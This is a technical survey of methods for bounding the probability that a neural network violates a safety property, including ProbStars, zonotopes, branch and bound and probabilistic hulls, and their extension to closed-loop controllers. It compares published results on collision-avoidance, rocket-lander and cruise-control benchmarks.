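Growth need not occur at every step, because small weights shrink the terms and terms from the same neuron can partly cancel. A zonotope allows this cancellation because it records where each term came from. Plain interval arithmetic loses these connections, and Goubault and colleagues warn that the resulting error grows with network depth.

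Measurements on trained networks support this. Wang and Tsiotras reimplemented Weng and colleagues' method, whose code is not public, and ran it on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They added Gaussian noise to 30 images per network and asked whether the correct class would win with at least 95% probability. The table shows the share of these questions the method answered.

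| Images and neurons per layer | 2 hidden layers | 6 hidden layers | 10 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 256 | 70% | 23% | 17% |
| MNIST, 1,024 | 67% | 20% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 256 | 97% | 60% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,024 | 93% | 67% | 50% |

Each network had its own training run, so depth is not the only difference between columns. On the MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer, a branch-and-bound method, which starts from similar linear bounds and then splits neurons, settled between 97% and 100% of the questions at every depth. Most of the failures on those networks therefore come from the relaxation.

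### Confidence ellipsoids

An early method avoids distributions inside the network by attaching one probability to one set of inputs. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, start from an ellipsoid that contains the input with probability at least p. For a Gaussian in n dimensions, it is the set

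(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ χ²ₙ(p),

where χ²ₙ(p) is the value that a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom stays below with probability p. If the network maps every point of the ellipsoid to a safe output, the output is safe with probability at least p, and the violation probability is at most 1 − p.

The network's outputs on this ellipsoid are hard to compute exactly, so the method encloses them in another ellipsoid. It describes each ReLU y = max(0, x) by the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y² = xy, which together define it exactly. It then relaxes this description by enforcing only a weighted sum of the conditions, with adjustable weights. Further conditions link pairs of neurons and tighten the result. The method solves a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, to find the weights that give the smallest enclosing ellipsoid.

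Unlike ProbStars, the approach does not need a Gaussian input. If only the input's mean and covariance are known, Chebyshev's inequality gives an ellipsoid with n/(1 − p) in place of χ²ₙ(p), but this ellipsoid is larger. For two inputs and p = 0.95, the limit rises from 6.0 to 40, which makes the ellipsoid about 2.6 times as wide in every direction.

Much of the precision is lost before any relaxation, because every input outside the input ellipsoid counts as a possible violation, wherever the real violations are. In the two-neuron network with the original unsafe region, y₁ ≤ −1 and y₂ ≥ 2, the nearest violating input lies 1.5 standard deviations from the mean in both coordinates. An ellipsoid that excludes this input can contain at most 1 − e^(−2.25) ≈ 0.895 of the probability. Even if the outputs were calculated exactly, the upper bound on the violation probability would be 0.105, about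 25 times the true value of 0.0043.

The bound from an ellipsoid gets looser as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the violating inputs are those beyond a flat boundary three standard deviations from the mean, which has probability 0.00135 in any number of dimensions. The best bound from an ellipsoid centred on the mean is 0.011 with two inputs, 0.11 with five (as in the collision-avoidance networks) and 0.44 with nine (as in the rocket lander's).

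Fazlyab and colleagues demonstrated the method on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and a single hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons. For deeper networks, they propose enclosing one layer at a time, which requires that no layer is wider than the one before and that every weight matrix has full rank. The collision-avoidance networks do not meet the first condition, because they go from 5 inputs to 50 neurons. The alternative is to solve one large program for the whole network, in which each of the 44,850 pairs formed by 300 neurons could have a weight.

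Wang and Tsiotras later tried the method on 30 random networks with five inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons. In 24 of them, the output was positive with the required 95% probability, but the method certified none. On their larger networks, it ran out of memory or exceeded the two-minute time limit.

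## Guaranteed probability bounds by other methods

Goubault and Putot criticise ProbStars because its sets are guaranteed but its probabilities are not. They reran the "exact" algorithm on one computer and got three different values, which supports the criticism. In principle, ProbStars could provide guaranteed upper limits on the probabilities. Botev's method gives an upper limit on a polytope's probability as well as an estimate, and dropping surplus inequalities can only enlarge the polytope, so a tool could add up these upper limits and the result would still be guaranteed, though it might be loose.

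Three other methods avoid the difficult integrals by cutting the input space into boxes. For independent inputs, the product formula gives the probability of each box directly. An ordinary yes/no verification method then examines each box. It may prove that every input in the box is safe, prove that every input causes a violation, or leave the box undecided. If U is the total probability of the unsafe boxes and R that of the undecided ones, the violation probability p satisfies

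U ≤ p ≤ U + R.

StarV's filter gives bounds of the same form, but it counts every improbable branch as uncertain, even one that a quick check would prove safe. Here R contains only boxes that the verifier examined and could not decide. The three methods differ mainly in how they choose the cuts.

### Dempster-Shafer zonotopes

Goubault and Putot make all the cuts in advance:

1. Divide the range of each input into intervals of equal probability.
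2. Form a box from every combination of intervals, and multiply the probabilities of its intervals to get its weight. This step requires independent inputs.
3. Propagate each box through the network as a separate zonotope, relaxing any neuron that is undecided on that box.
4. Add the weights of the zonotopes that lie wholly in the unsafe region to get the lower bound. Add the weights of all those that might touch it to get the upper bound.

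The name comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which attaches probability to sets instead of single points. A weight fixes how much probability a box holds but not how that probability is spread inside it. The bounds therefore hold for every distribution consistent with these weights.

The number of zonotopes stays constant through the network, whereas the number of ProbStar branches grows. However, the number of zonotopes increases exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each of nine inputs into ten intervals would make a billion boxes.

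In the two-neuron network, cutting the input region lowers the upper bound. Suppose the inputs are uniform and the violation is y₁ ≤ −2, which has probability zero. Splitting each input's range into two intervals gives four boxes, each with weight 0.25. On the box where x₁ is between 0 and 2 and x₂ is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is always active and only the first needs relaxing. The resulting zonotope reaches down to y₁ = −7/3, so the box might contain a violation. The zonotopes for the other three boxes never go below y₁ = −1. The upper bound is therefore 0.25, compared with 0.5 when a single zonotope covers the whole input region.

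More cuts tighten the bound, because smaller boxes need less relaxation. A single zonotope never gets below 0.25 on this problem.

| Intervals per input | Boxes | Published upper bound | Weight of boxes that contain a violating input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.000251 |

The last column is derived from the geometry. The violating inputs form the segment from (1, 1) to (2, 1), and any box that touches it should count towards the upper bound. With 100 or more intervals, the published bound is too low. The lowest value of y₁ is exactly −2 on most boxes that touch the segment, so rounding errors probably caused many of them to be classed as safe. The published bound still holds for uniform inputs, where the true probability is zero. But the method is supposed to cover every distribution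 with these weights, including one that puts a box's whole weight on its edge. Rounding each range outwards would restore the guarantee.

With Gaussian inputs and 1,000 intervals, the published range is 0.00006 to 0.00011, which excludes zero. This is probably because the program appears to move the Gaussian's tail probability from outside the box onto its edge, so that x₂ is exactly 1 with probability 0.00135. Multiplying this by 0.067, the probability that x₁ is at least 1, gives 0.00009, which is within the published range. StarV instead leaves the tails out. An upper bound from the zonotopes is still valid for StarV's definition of the violation probability, but a lower bound may be too high by as much as the probability outside the box.

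For property P2 of the collision-avoidance networks, Goubault and Putot divided the five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, which makes 600,000 boxes. The two angles got the most intervals because their ranges are the widest. On network 1-6, they bounded the violation probability between 0 and 0.020, so about 12,000 boxes remained undecided.

The zonotope run took 46 seconds on one core of a MacBook. On the same MacBook, filtered ProbStar took 1,489 seconds with one core, about 32 times as long, and 425 seconds with eight. StarV's developers published a time of 206 seconds for their filtered algorithm in 2023, measured on a different computer.

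This method still requires choosing the number of intervals for each input. A simple automatic procedure starts with one interval per input and repeatedly refines the inputs that affect the result most. On network 1-6, it stopped after 112 seconds with a range of 0 to 0.0276, which is wider than the range from the hand-picked cuts but about half as wide as filtered ProbStar's.

### Branch and bound

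Cutting in advance spends as much effort on regions that are plainly safe as on those near a violation. The algorithm in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, decides where to cut as it runs. Applied to a violation probability, it works as follows:

1. Start with the whole input space as one undecided box, and with bounds of 0 and 1 on p.
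2. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probabilities, as many as the processor can handle at once.
3. Bound a score that is non-negative for violations and negative for safe outputs. CROWN, a widely used verification method, does this with linear functions of the input.
4. If the score is never negative on a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound on p. If it is always negative, subtract the probability from the upper bound.
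5. Cut each remaining box in two, and return to step 2.

A box can be cut along any input, and the simplest rule is to halve its longest side. Boetius and colleagues also use a rule that tries a cut along each input, estimates the resulting bounds with quick interval arithmetic, and keeps the most promising cut.

We return to the two-neuron network with Gaussian inputs and the original unsafe region, y₁ ≤ −1 and y₂ ≥ 2. We first cut the input box at x₁ = 0. Linear bounds show that y₂ is at most 1.5 on the left half, so that half is safe. We then cut the right half at x₂ = 0. In its lower part y₁ is at least −2/3, so that part is safe too. Two more cuts, at x₁ = 1 and then at x₂ = 0.5, separate the rectangle with x₁ from 1 to 2 and x₂ from 0.5 to 1. Both neurons are active there, so the bounds are exact and show that every input in the rectangle causes a violation.

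| Box | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ from −2 to 0, x₂ from −1 to 1 | safe | 0.497 |
| x₁ from 0 to 2, x₂ from −1 to 0 | safe | 0.249 |
| x₁ from 0 to 1, x₂ from 0 to 1 | undecided | 0.216 |
| x₁ from 1 to 2, x₂ from 0 to 0.5 | undecided | 0.028 |
| x₁ from 1 to 2, x₂ from 0.5 to 1 | unsafe | 0.0043 |

After four cuts, p is between 0.0043 and 0.249. The lower bound equals the true value because the violating inputs happen to form a box whose sides lie on the cuts. The two undecided boxes contain no violations except on their edges, so further cuts reduce the upper bound.

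If the requirement is only that at most 30% of inputs cause a violation, the algorithm can stop here. It can also check requirements that combine several probabilities, such as a rule that a hiring network's acceptance rate for disadvantaged applicants must be at least 80% of its rate for advantaged ones. The algorithm bounds each probability in the ratio and refines the bounds until it is certain whether the requirement holds.

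The algorithm doesn't need an input box to keep the computation finite. When a side is unbounded in both directions, the algorithm cuts it at 0, then cuts the positive part at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the negative part likewise. For a standard Gaussian, less than 10⁻¹⁵ of the probability lies above 8. Working without a box removes the 1.3% of the probability that StarV leaves outside its five-input boxes.

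Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds are valid at every stage and that they converge to p, provided the probability that the score equals zero is itself zero. A ReLU network can violate this condition. The two-neuron network outputs (0, 0) for about 35% of its inputs, so if outputs with y₂ ≤ 0 were unsafe, the score −y₂ would be zero for those inputs. Moving the threshold slightly restores the condition. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, and the authors leave rounding errors to later work.

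On a robustness problem for the collision-avoidance networks, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, while the earlier verifier SpaceScanner took 33 minutes. This problem differs from P2, so neither time is comparable with StarV's.

### Probabilistic hulls

Halving a box ignores where the violations begin. If they begin just beyond the midpoint, one half stays undecided and needs many more cuts. Li and colleagues instead use random samples to place the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. They call the resulting boxes probabilistic hulls.

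1. Take the undecided hull with the highest probability.
2. Draw sample inputs from it and run the network on them. If some outputs are safe and others unsafe, discard most of the samples whose outputs lie far from the boundary.
3. Fit a regression tree to the samples that remain. This is a sequence of cuts, each along one input, that separates samples with different scores. A penalty discourages very thin slices.
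4. Make each leaf of the tree a new hull, and use CROWN to prove it safe or unsafe or leave it undecided.
5. Repeat until the undecided hulls are improbable enough.

The method uses the samples only to guide where it cuts. A hull counts as safe or unsafe only after CROWN has proved it, so the range remains valid even if unlucky samples make it wider.

The published rule for discarding samples keeps each one with probability e⁻ᵏ, where k is the sample's rank by distance from the boundary. This would leave fewer than two samples per batch on average, so the program must do something slightly different, probably rescaling k.

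The hull method treats the network as a black box when sampling, and CROWN can handle curved activation functions, so the method also works for networks that ProbStars cannot represent. Li and colleagues trained tanh versions of nine collision-avoidance networks and limited each run to 1,800 seconds. The hull method finished on all nine networks, taking between 60 and 1,339 seconds. Halving the longest side finished on two and gave wider ranges on every network.

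The halving method timed out after two hours on all nine original ReLU networks. This is weak evidence against the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, because Li and colleagues used only its simplest cutting rule. Branch and bound also gives valid bounds whenever it stops, but the results for these nine networks omit them.

### Checking the comparison with ProbStars

For P2, Li and colleagues report that hulls leave less probability undecided than ProbStar on all nine networks, for example 0.015 against 0.063 on network 1-6. Several details in their tables need correcting or explaining before readers can rely on them.

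The table lists 0.997192 as ProbStar's upper bound on the safe probability for network 1-6. At least 0.28% of inputs would then cause a violation, which is 150 times StarV's exact value from 2023. The filtered lower bound on the violation probability from that year, 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, corresponds to an upper bound of 0.999997 on the safe probability. The table therefore probably omits three nines from 0.999997192. Restoring them raises ProbStar's undecided probability slightly, to 0.066.

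Li and colleagues describe P2 with its inequality reversed, but their numbers fit the original property. StarV's exact values from 2023 lie inside the hull method's ranges for all nine networks, which would be very unlikely if the two tools had checked opposite properties.

Both columns also seem to include the probability outside the input box. ProbStar's figures exceed the widths published in 2023 by 0.0134, which is the probability outside a box that extends three standard deviations from the mean. The hull results suggest that Li and colleagues used the same box here instead of the larger region they describe. Their proven safe probability never exceeds 0.9866, the probability inside that box, for any of these networks, and it comes within 0.0002 of that value for two of the tanh networks.

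Subtracting 0.0134 from the hull results gives the uncertainty inside the box. The table below compares it with the width of the zonotope ranges and the 2023 results for filtered ProbStar.

| Network | ProbStar, p_f = 10⁻⁵ | Zonotopes | Hulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 2-2 | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.054 |
| 2-9 | 0.107 | 0.077 | 0.032 |
| 3-1 | 0.042 | 0.071 | 0.035 |
| 3-6 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.054 |
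| 3-7 | 0.073 | 0.136 | 0.063 |
| 4-1 | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.025 |
| 4-7 | 0.087 | 0.093 | 0.052 |
| 5-3 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.013 |

Hulls give the narrowest range on every network. Their range is about 28 times narrower than ProbStar's on network 1-6, but only 1.2 to 3.3 times narrower on the others. The result on network 1-6 overstates the method's advantage, because Li and colleagues tried 250 combinations of settings on that network with this same property and then used the best one everywhere. The zonotopes also do best on network 1-6, so it may be easy for boxes in general.

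Zonotopes do better than ProbStar on three networks and worse on six, mostly by small margins. They took 40 to 52 seconds per network, compared with published times of 140 to 505 seconds for ProbStar. For P3 on network 1-7 and P4 on network 1-9, zonotopes proved in at most 0.25 seconds that every input in the box causes a violation. StarV's filtered algorithm took about four seconds on each and gave probabilities near 0.98, partly because it leaves out the tails.

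The running times in the hull paper are less trustworthy than the bounds. With parallel processing, hulls took 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics card and ProbStar took 145 to 747 seconds on ordinary processor cores. Hulls were faster on every network, but the hardware was different. The paper also gives times without parallel processing, and for ProbStar these are 8.996 times the parallel ones on all nine networks. Separate measurements would not give such a constant ratio, so someone probably calculated one set from the other.

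For the rocket lander, Li and colleagues used the higher threshold of 10⁻³ for both methods. The table shows the width of each range, with the 2023 ProbStar results for comparison.

| Network and property | ProbStar, 10⁻⁵ | Zonotopes | ProbStar, 10⁻³ | Hulls, 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, right tilt | 0.067 | 0.034 | 0.715 | 0.651 |
| 0, left tilt | 0.105 | 0.014 | 0.832 | 0.263 |
| 1, right tilt | 0.054 | 0.020 | 0.554 | 0.230 |
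| 1, left tilt | 0.016 | 0.0006 | 0.357 | 0.079 |

At the same threshold, hulls leave less undecided than ProbStar in all four cases, though only slightly less in one of them. Zonotopes, which Li and colleagues did not test, give much narrower ranges than either. Zonotopes took 69 to 84 seconds on a laptop, and hulls took 13 to 34 seconds on a graphics card. A lower threshold would presumably have narrowed the ranges for hulls but taken longer. The parallel times for ProbStar contain another probable copying error, because two different cases have the same time, 225.331 seconds.

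### When the distribution is uncertain

All these comparisons assume independent Gaussian inputs with known means and variances, but an engineer may know only that a sensor's average error lies within certain limits. A p-box can represent this knowledge as the set of all distributions whose cumulative distribution functions lie between a lower and an upper bound.

Suppose the mean of x₂ in the two-neuron network could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, while its standard deviation is still ⅓. The cumulative distribution function for a mean of −0.1 is the upper bound, because smaller values are then more likely, and the function for a mean of 0.1 is the lower bound. A violation requires x₂ to be between 0.5 and 1, which now has a probability between 0.032 and 0.115. Multiplying by the corresponding probability for x₁, 0.0655, gives a violation probability between 0.0021 and 0.0075. It was 0.0043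 with the mean fixed at zero, so a shift of less than a third of a standard deviation can change the violation probability by a factor of almost two.

If every distribution in the p-box had to be Gaussian, the range would be 0.0023 to 0.0073. Allowing non-Gaussian distributions between the two bounds therefore widens the range only slightly here.

Dempster-Shafer zonotopes accept p-boxes directly. The program converts each p-box into weighted intervals, which overlap when the distribution is uncertain, and then proceeds as before. StarV takes a single Gaussian. Its branches do not depend on the Gaussian if the box stays the same, so one could run the exact algorithm once, keep the branches, and repeat only the integrals for different means. This would show how sensitive the result is to the mean, but it would not give a bound for the means not tested.

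Measurements can also supply a p-box. With 1,000 independent measurements of an input, the true cumulative distribution function lies within 0.043 of the observed one at every point, with 95% confidence. Bounds computed from such a p-box hold only with that confidence.

Dependence between inputs can matter even more than their means. Every violation in the two-neuron example has both inputs at least 1.5 standard deviations above their means. Each input has a probability of 0.067 of being that high. The probability that both are is 0.0045 if the inputs are independent, but it could be anything from 0 to 0.067 if nothing is known about their dependence.

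A copula describes the dependence separately from the individual distributions. It is a function C with

P(X₁ ≤ x₁ and X₂ ≤ x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂)),

where F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative distribution functions of the two inputs. Independence corresponds to C(u, v) = uv, and inputs that always rise and fall together correspond to C(u, v) = min(u, v). An imprecise copula gives a lower and an upper bound on C, just as a p-box does for a single distribution.

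In the example, u and v are both 0.933, and the probability that both inputs exceed their limits is 1 − u − v + C(u, v). Suppose C lies between uv and 0.8uv + 0.2 min(u, v), which allows moderate positive dependence. The probability is then between 0.0045 and 0.017, a range about one fifth as wide as when the dependence is completely unknown.

*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) shows how to carry such bounds through a network. Each input interval gets a minimum and a maximum weight instead of a single weight. The imprecise copula then gives a minimum and a maximum weight for every box, and the method uses these to calculate the intervals and imprecise copula for the next layer's neurons. At a ReLU, it merges all the intervals that reach zero or below, because it cannot calculate exactly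 how much probability the ReLU sends to zero.

The method is hard to scale because computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, and the number of intervals also multiplies at every layer. In a layer of 50 neurons, as in the collision-avoidance networks, two intervals per neuron make 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method and expect it to need further merging to be practical.

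### Where ProbStars keep an advantage

A ProbStar can start from a correlated Gaussian and a region with slanted faces, while the product formula needs independent inputs and boxes. The difference is smaller than it seems, because a Gaussian input with mean μ and covariance Σ = AAᵀ can be written as Ax + μ, where the entries of x are independent standard Gaussians. Boetius and colleagues excluded correlated Gaussians in an early version of their paper, but later handled them by adding a layer to the front of the network that computes Ax + μ, so that the program can cut x into boxes. Li and colleagues handle correlation by aligning their hulls with the covariance matrix. Goubault and Putot restrict their method to independent inputs, but an extra layer would work there too if the covariance were known, because affine maps turn zonotopes into zonotopes.

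When the inputs also have limits, the extra layer can turn those limits into slanted boundaries that no finite set of boxes can follow exactly. For example, suppose two standard Gaussian inputs have a correlation of 0.8, so that the second equals 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. An upper limit of 1 on the second input then becomes 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ ≤ 1, which a ProbStar can include as one more inequality.

For an input region P with slanted faces, Boetius and colleagues enclose P in a box and use

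P(violation | P) = P(violation and in P) / P(in P).

The algorithm has to bound both probabilities on the right-hand side, and uncertainty in either one widens the bounds on their ratio. If the numerator is between 0.010 and 0.012 and the denominator is between 0.20 and 0.22, the ratio is between 0.045 and 0.060.

Slanted boundaries also arise inside the network, since most ReLU splits and safety boundaries are slanted. Along a flat slanted boundary, halving the width of the boxes roughly halves the undecided probability but multiplies the number of boxes on the boundary by 2ᵈ⁻¹ for d inputs. This factor is 16 for the collision-avoidance networks and 256 for the rocket lander. The guaranteed ranges therefore shrink slowly once they are a few hundredths wide. ProbStars represent each slanted face with a single inequality, so the exact algorithm can produce estimates as small as 10⁻⁹, although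 without a guarantee.

Zonotopes and hulls can both prove, in less than 50 seconds, that network 1-6 violates P2 on at most 2% of inputs. If the limit is one input in 10,000, both ranges are too wide to show whether the network meets it, and the only evidence comes from sampling and StarV's estimate.

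## Networks that control a physical system

So far, each violation probability has concerned a single decision by a network. A network that drives a car makes a new decision several times a second, and each decision changes the network's next input. The physical process that the network controls is called the plant, and the two together form a closed-loop system. An engineer wants to know how likely such a system is to reach an unsafe state within a certain number of steps.

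ProbStars can answer this when the initial state is Gaussian, the controller is a ReLU network f, and the plant is linear and advances in discrete steps:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), with u(k) = f(x(k)).

The vector x(k) is the state after k steps, for example a position and a speed. The vector u(k) is the control, for example an acceleration, and A and B are fixed matrices.

### Following the loop

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) worked out the exact algorithm for ordinary star sets in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*. Suppose the state at step k lies in a star with centre c and basis V.

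1. Pass the star through the controller, which splits it into branches. In branch j, the control is c̃ⱼ + Ṽⱼα, and α must satisfy the inequalities Cⱼα ≤ dⱼ.
2. Apply the same inequalities to the state, because only those states lead to that control.
3. Combine the two into the next state, x(k+1) = (Ac + Bc̃ⱼ) + (AV + BṼⱼ)α.
4. Repeat with every new star.

Step 3 is exact because the state and the control are functions of the same predicate variables α. The plant update only adds matrices, so it causes no splits. In a ProbStar, the Gaussian distribution of α stays the same throughout the run.

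A ProbStar trace records one branch's history as a list of ProbStars, one for each time step. When a branch splits, both new traces contain the earlier ProbStars, restricted by the new inequality. As with a network's branches, the probabilities of the traces add up to the input mass.

### A one-dimensional example

Take a system with one state variable and a controller with a single neuron:

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5·ReLU(x(k)).

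The initial state x(0) = α is a standard Gaussian cut off at −3 and 3. The neuron splits the set of initial states at zero. If α ≥ 0, the control is α and the next state is α/2. If α ≤ 0, the control is 0 and the state stays at α.

Neither branch splits again. On the positive branch, the state is never negative, so the neuron stays active and halves the state at every step. On the negative branch, the neuron stays inactive and the state doesn't change. The system therefore has only two traces, (α, α/2, α/4, …) and (α, α, α, …), however long it runs. If states above 0.5 are unsafe, only the positive branch can reach one.

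| Step | State on the positive branch | Unsafe if | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | α | α > 0.5 | 0.307 |
| 1 | α/2 | α > 1 | 0.157 |
| 2 | α/4 | α > 2 | 0.0214 |
| 3 | α/8 | α > 4 | 0 |

The value for step 2 is Φ(3) − Φ(2). The probability at step 3 is zero only because the input box stops at 3. Without the box, it would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

A method that ignores the link between state and control is much less accurate. The initial state ranges from −3 to 3 and the control from 0 to 3. If any state could occur with any control, x(1) would range from −4.5 to 3 and x(2) from −6 to 3, but the true range of x(2) is −3 to 0.75. Treating the state and the control as independent also overestimates the probability that x(1) exceeds 0.5, giving about 0.25 instead of 0.157.

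### Many steps make a deep network

Running a controller for T steps is like running a network T times as deep. A ReLU network can carry the state past the controller at each step with two extra neurons per state variable, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). StarV doesn't need these neurons because each star already stores the state. Running a controller with 100 neurons for 50 steps still takes 5,000 neuron evaluations, each of which could split a branch.

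How many splits occur depends on the system's behaviour. The one-dimensional example pulls positive states towards zero and never needs more than two branches. Now consider a different system with one state variable and two neurons:

x(k+1) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x(k)) − 2·ReLU(−x(k)).

This maps the interval from −1 to 1 onto itself, folding it in half and stretching it back to full length. Every branch splits in two at every step, so there are 2ᵀ branches after T steps.

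The probability lost to the filter adds up over time steps, as it does over layers. If the folding system starts from a Gaussian with standard deviation ⅓, cut off at −1 and 1, and the threshold is p_f = 10⁻⁵, then even the most probable branch is below the threshold by step 18. The algorithm has then deleted every branch, and its bounds on any violation probability at that step are 0 and 0.9973. In the first example, the same filter deletes nothing.

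Yes/no verification can also keep the number of sets down by enclosing all the stars in one box after each step and continuing from there. A ProbStar tool can't do this, because the box needs new predicate variables, and their distribution is no longer the original Gaussian.

### Emergency braking and cruise control

Tran, Cai and colleagues tested their algorithm on an emergency braking system that stops a car before it hits a stationary obstacle. The state consists of the distance d to the obstacle, in metres, and the car's speed v, in metres per second. Each step lasts 1/15 of a second:

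d(k+1) = d(k) − v(k)/15 and v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k)/15.

The controller, trained by reinforcement learning in a driving simulator, has hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLUs and outputs a braking force of at most 1. A second network, with 80 neurons, converts the force and the speed into the acceleration u. Both networks and the plant use the speed. Methods based on polyhedra or intervals lost the connection between these uses, and their errors grew uncontrollably after two steps.

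Star sets kept the connection. The table gives the running times for initial distances from 97 to 97.5 metres and speeds from 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second.

| Steps | Exact stars | One box per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 s | 10 s |
| 10 | 32 s | 21 s |
| 20 | 163 s | 43 s |
| 30 | 400 s | 64 s |
| 40 | 532 s | 83 s |
| 50 | 831 s | 104 s |

The box method takes about 2 seconds at every step. The exact method takes 2.5 seconds for the first step and an average of 30 seconds per step over the last ten. Its time grows much more slowly than if it doubled at every step, probably because the initial region is small and has only two dimensions. However, the fifty steps cover only 3.3 seconds of driving, and in a simulated run from a similar starting point the car took 8.5 seconds to stop.

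The safety requirement compares the time to collision with the time a full braking action takes. Time to collision is a nonlinear function of distance, speed and acceleration, so the unsafe part of a star can have a curved boundary. Tran and colleagues bounded this time with a separate optimisation, which is enough for a yes/no verdict. To compute a violation probability, it is simplest to use a linear requirement, such as keeping the distance above two metres.

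The cruise-control model has a linear requirement from the start. It describes a car that follows another one, and its six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. In the version that Tran and colleagues used to test NNV, a car's acceleration γ responds gradually to the commanded acceleration a:

dγ/dt = −2γ + 2a − 0.0001v².

The last term represents drag. Dropping it makes the plant linear. If the command stays constant for each control period of 0.1 seconds, the exact update is

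γ(k+1) = 0.819γ(k) + 0.181a(k),

and the speeds and positions have similar formulas. The controller has five layers of 20 ReLUs. The gap between the cars must be at least 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, which is a single linear inequality in the state.

In the NNV test, the cars start 59 to 62 metres apart, the following car travels at 30 to 30.5 metres per second, and the car ahead suddenly brakes with a commanded acceleration of −5. The linear system was safe over the next five seconds when the car ahead started at 27 metres per second or more. NNV found violations in each of the three lower speed ranges tested, between 24 and 27 metres per second. A ProbStar could replace these safe-or-unsafe results with probabilities of violation, given a Gaussian distribution over the initial positions and speeds.

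With drag included, NNV found violations at every speed, even between 29 and 30 metres per second. Its developers attribute this to training the controller on the linear model. But at 30 metres per second, drag slows a car by only 0.045 metres per second squared. This reduces the distance the car travels in five seconds by about half a metre, and drag affects both cars. So something else may have differed between the two tests.

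StarV analyses the linear version of cruise control with ProbStar traces. Tran and colleagues report that this took 1.8 seconds for 10 steps and 29 seconds for 50, including the time to check a temporal property (a property that concerns several steps). Five times as many steps took 16 times as long, so here too computation time grew faster than the number of steps but much more slowly than in the worst case.

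### Disturbances at every step

In these models, only the initial state is random. Everything afterwards follows from it. A real car also meets gusts of wind and uneven roads, and its sensors make new errors at every reading. The usual model adds a random term to each step:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k).

If each disturbance w(k) is Gaussian, a ProbStar can represent it exactly. The disturbance gets its own predicate variables, with their own block in the covariance matrix, and the basis gains a column for each variable. These variables have a known distribution, unlike the variable that a relaxed neuron introduces.

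The difficulty is the number of variables. One disturbance per step for each of the six cruise-control variables adds 300 predicate variables over 50 steps, whereas Botev found minimax tilting generally reliable up to about 100 variables. Truncating each of the 300 at three standard deviations would also leave only 0.9973³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.44 of the probability inside the box, so the limits would have to be wider.

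Disturbances also create branches. If we add a disturbance to the system that halves positive states, a positive state can become negative at the next step and a negative state can become positive, so every branch splits at every step. After 20 steps there are more than a million branches, compared with two without the disturbance.

An error that stays constant during a run, such as a sensor that always reads slightly too high, is much easier to include because it needs only one extra variable, however many steps there are. Set-based methods can also handle disturbances that change but stay within limits, as in *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (2017). Limits alone are enough for a yes/no verdict, but they don't determine a probability.

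### Nonlinear plants

Drag, which grows with the square of the speed v, shows why nonlinear plants are a problem. For speeds between 20 and 30 metres per second, a program could replace v² by its tangent at 25, which is 50v − 625. The error is (v − 25)², which lies between 0 and 25. To cover it, a yes/no tool adds a new variable with that range. The error depends entirely on v, but the star does not record this. As with a relaxed neuron, the new variable has no known distribution, so a program could only bound the violation probability. The bounds would widen as errors accumulated.

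*POLAR-Express* (2023) notes that exact reachability is undecidable for general nonlinear systems, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. NNV over-approximates instead. It divides each control period into shorter steps, encloses the plant's behaviour over each one, and passes the last set to the controller.

A discrete-time analysis can also miss a brief violation between sampling instants, because it checks the state only at those instants.

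### Yes/no verification in 2025 and 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests tools that give yes/no verdicts on closed-loop systems, mostly with nonlinear plants. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) found in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the verdicts were essentially unchanged from 2025, when the same tools ran on the same benchmarks and hardware. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach, for instance, cut its time on one benchmark from 232 to 66 seconds.

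All four tools proved the cruise-control benchmark safe in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. The benchmark includes drag and a controller the same size as NNV's, but its scenario is gentler. The cars start at least 79 metres apart, and the car ahead brakes with a commanded acceleration of −2.

Other benchmarks remain difficult. No tool solved the spacecraft-docking problem, which has a linear plant but a nonlinear speed limit. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the tool CORA succeeded only when every range in the initial set was reduced to 40% of its width. The controllers are small by current standards, with at most five hidden layers and fewer than a thousand neurons.

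The way a controller was trained can affect running time more than its size does. In one benchmark, a robot steers around an obstacle using one of two controllers with identical layers. CORA took 412 seconds for the controller from standard training and 2.3 seconds for the one trained to be robust.

The timing of the feedback can also affect whether a system is found safe. The tool immrax models the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. It found a violation in a pendulum benchmark that the other three tools proved safe, so proving a system safe with one kind of timing doesn't prove it safe with the other.

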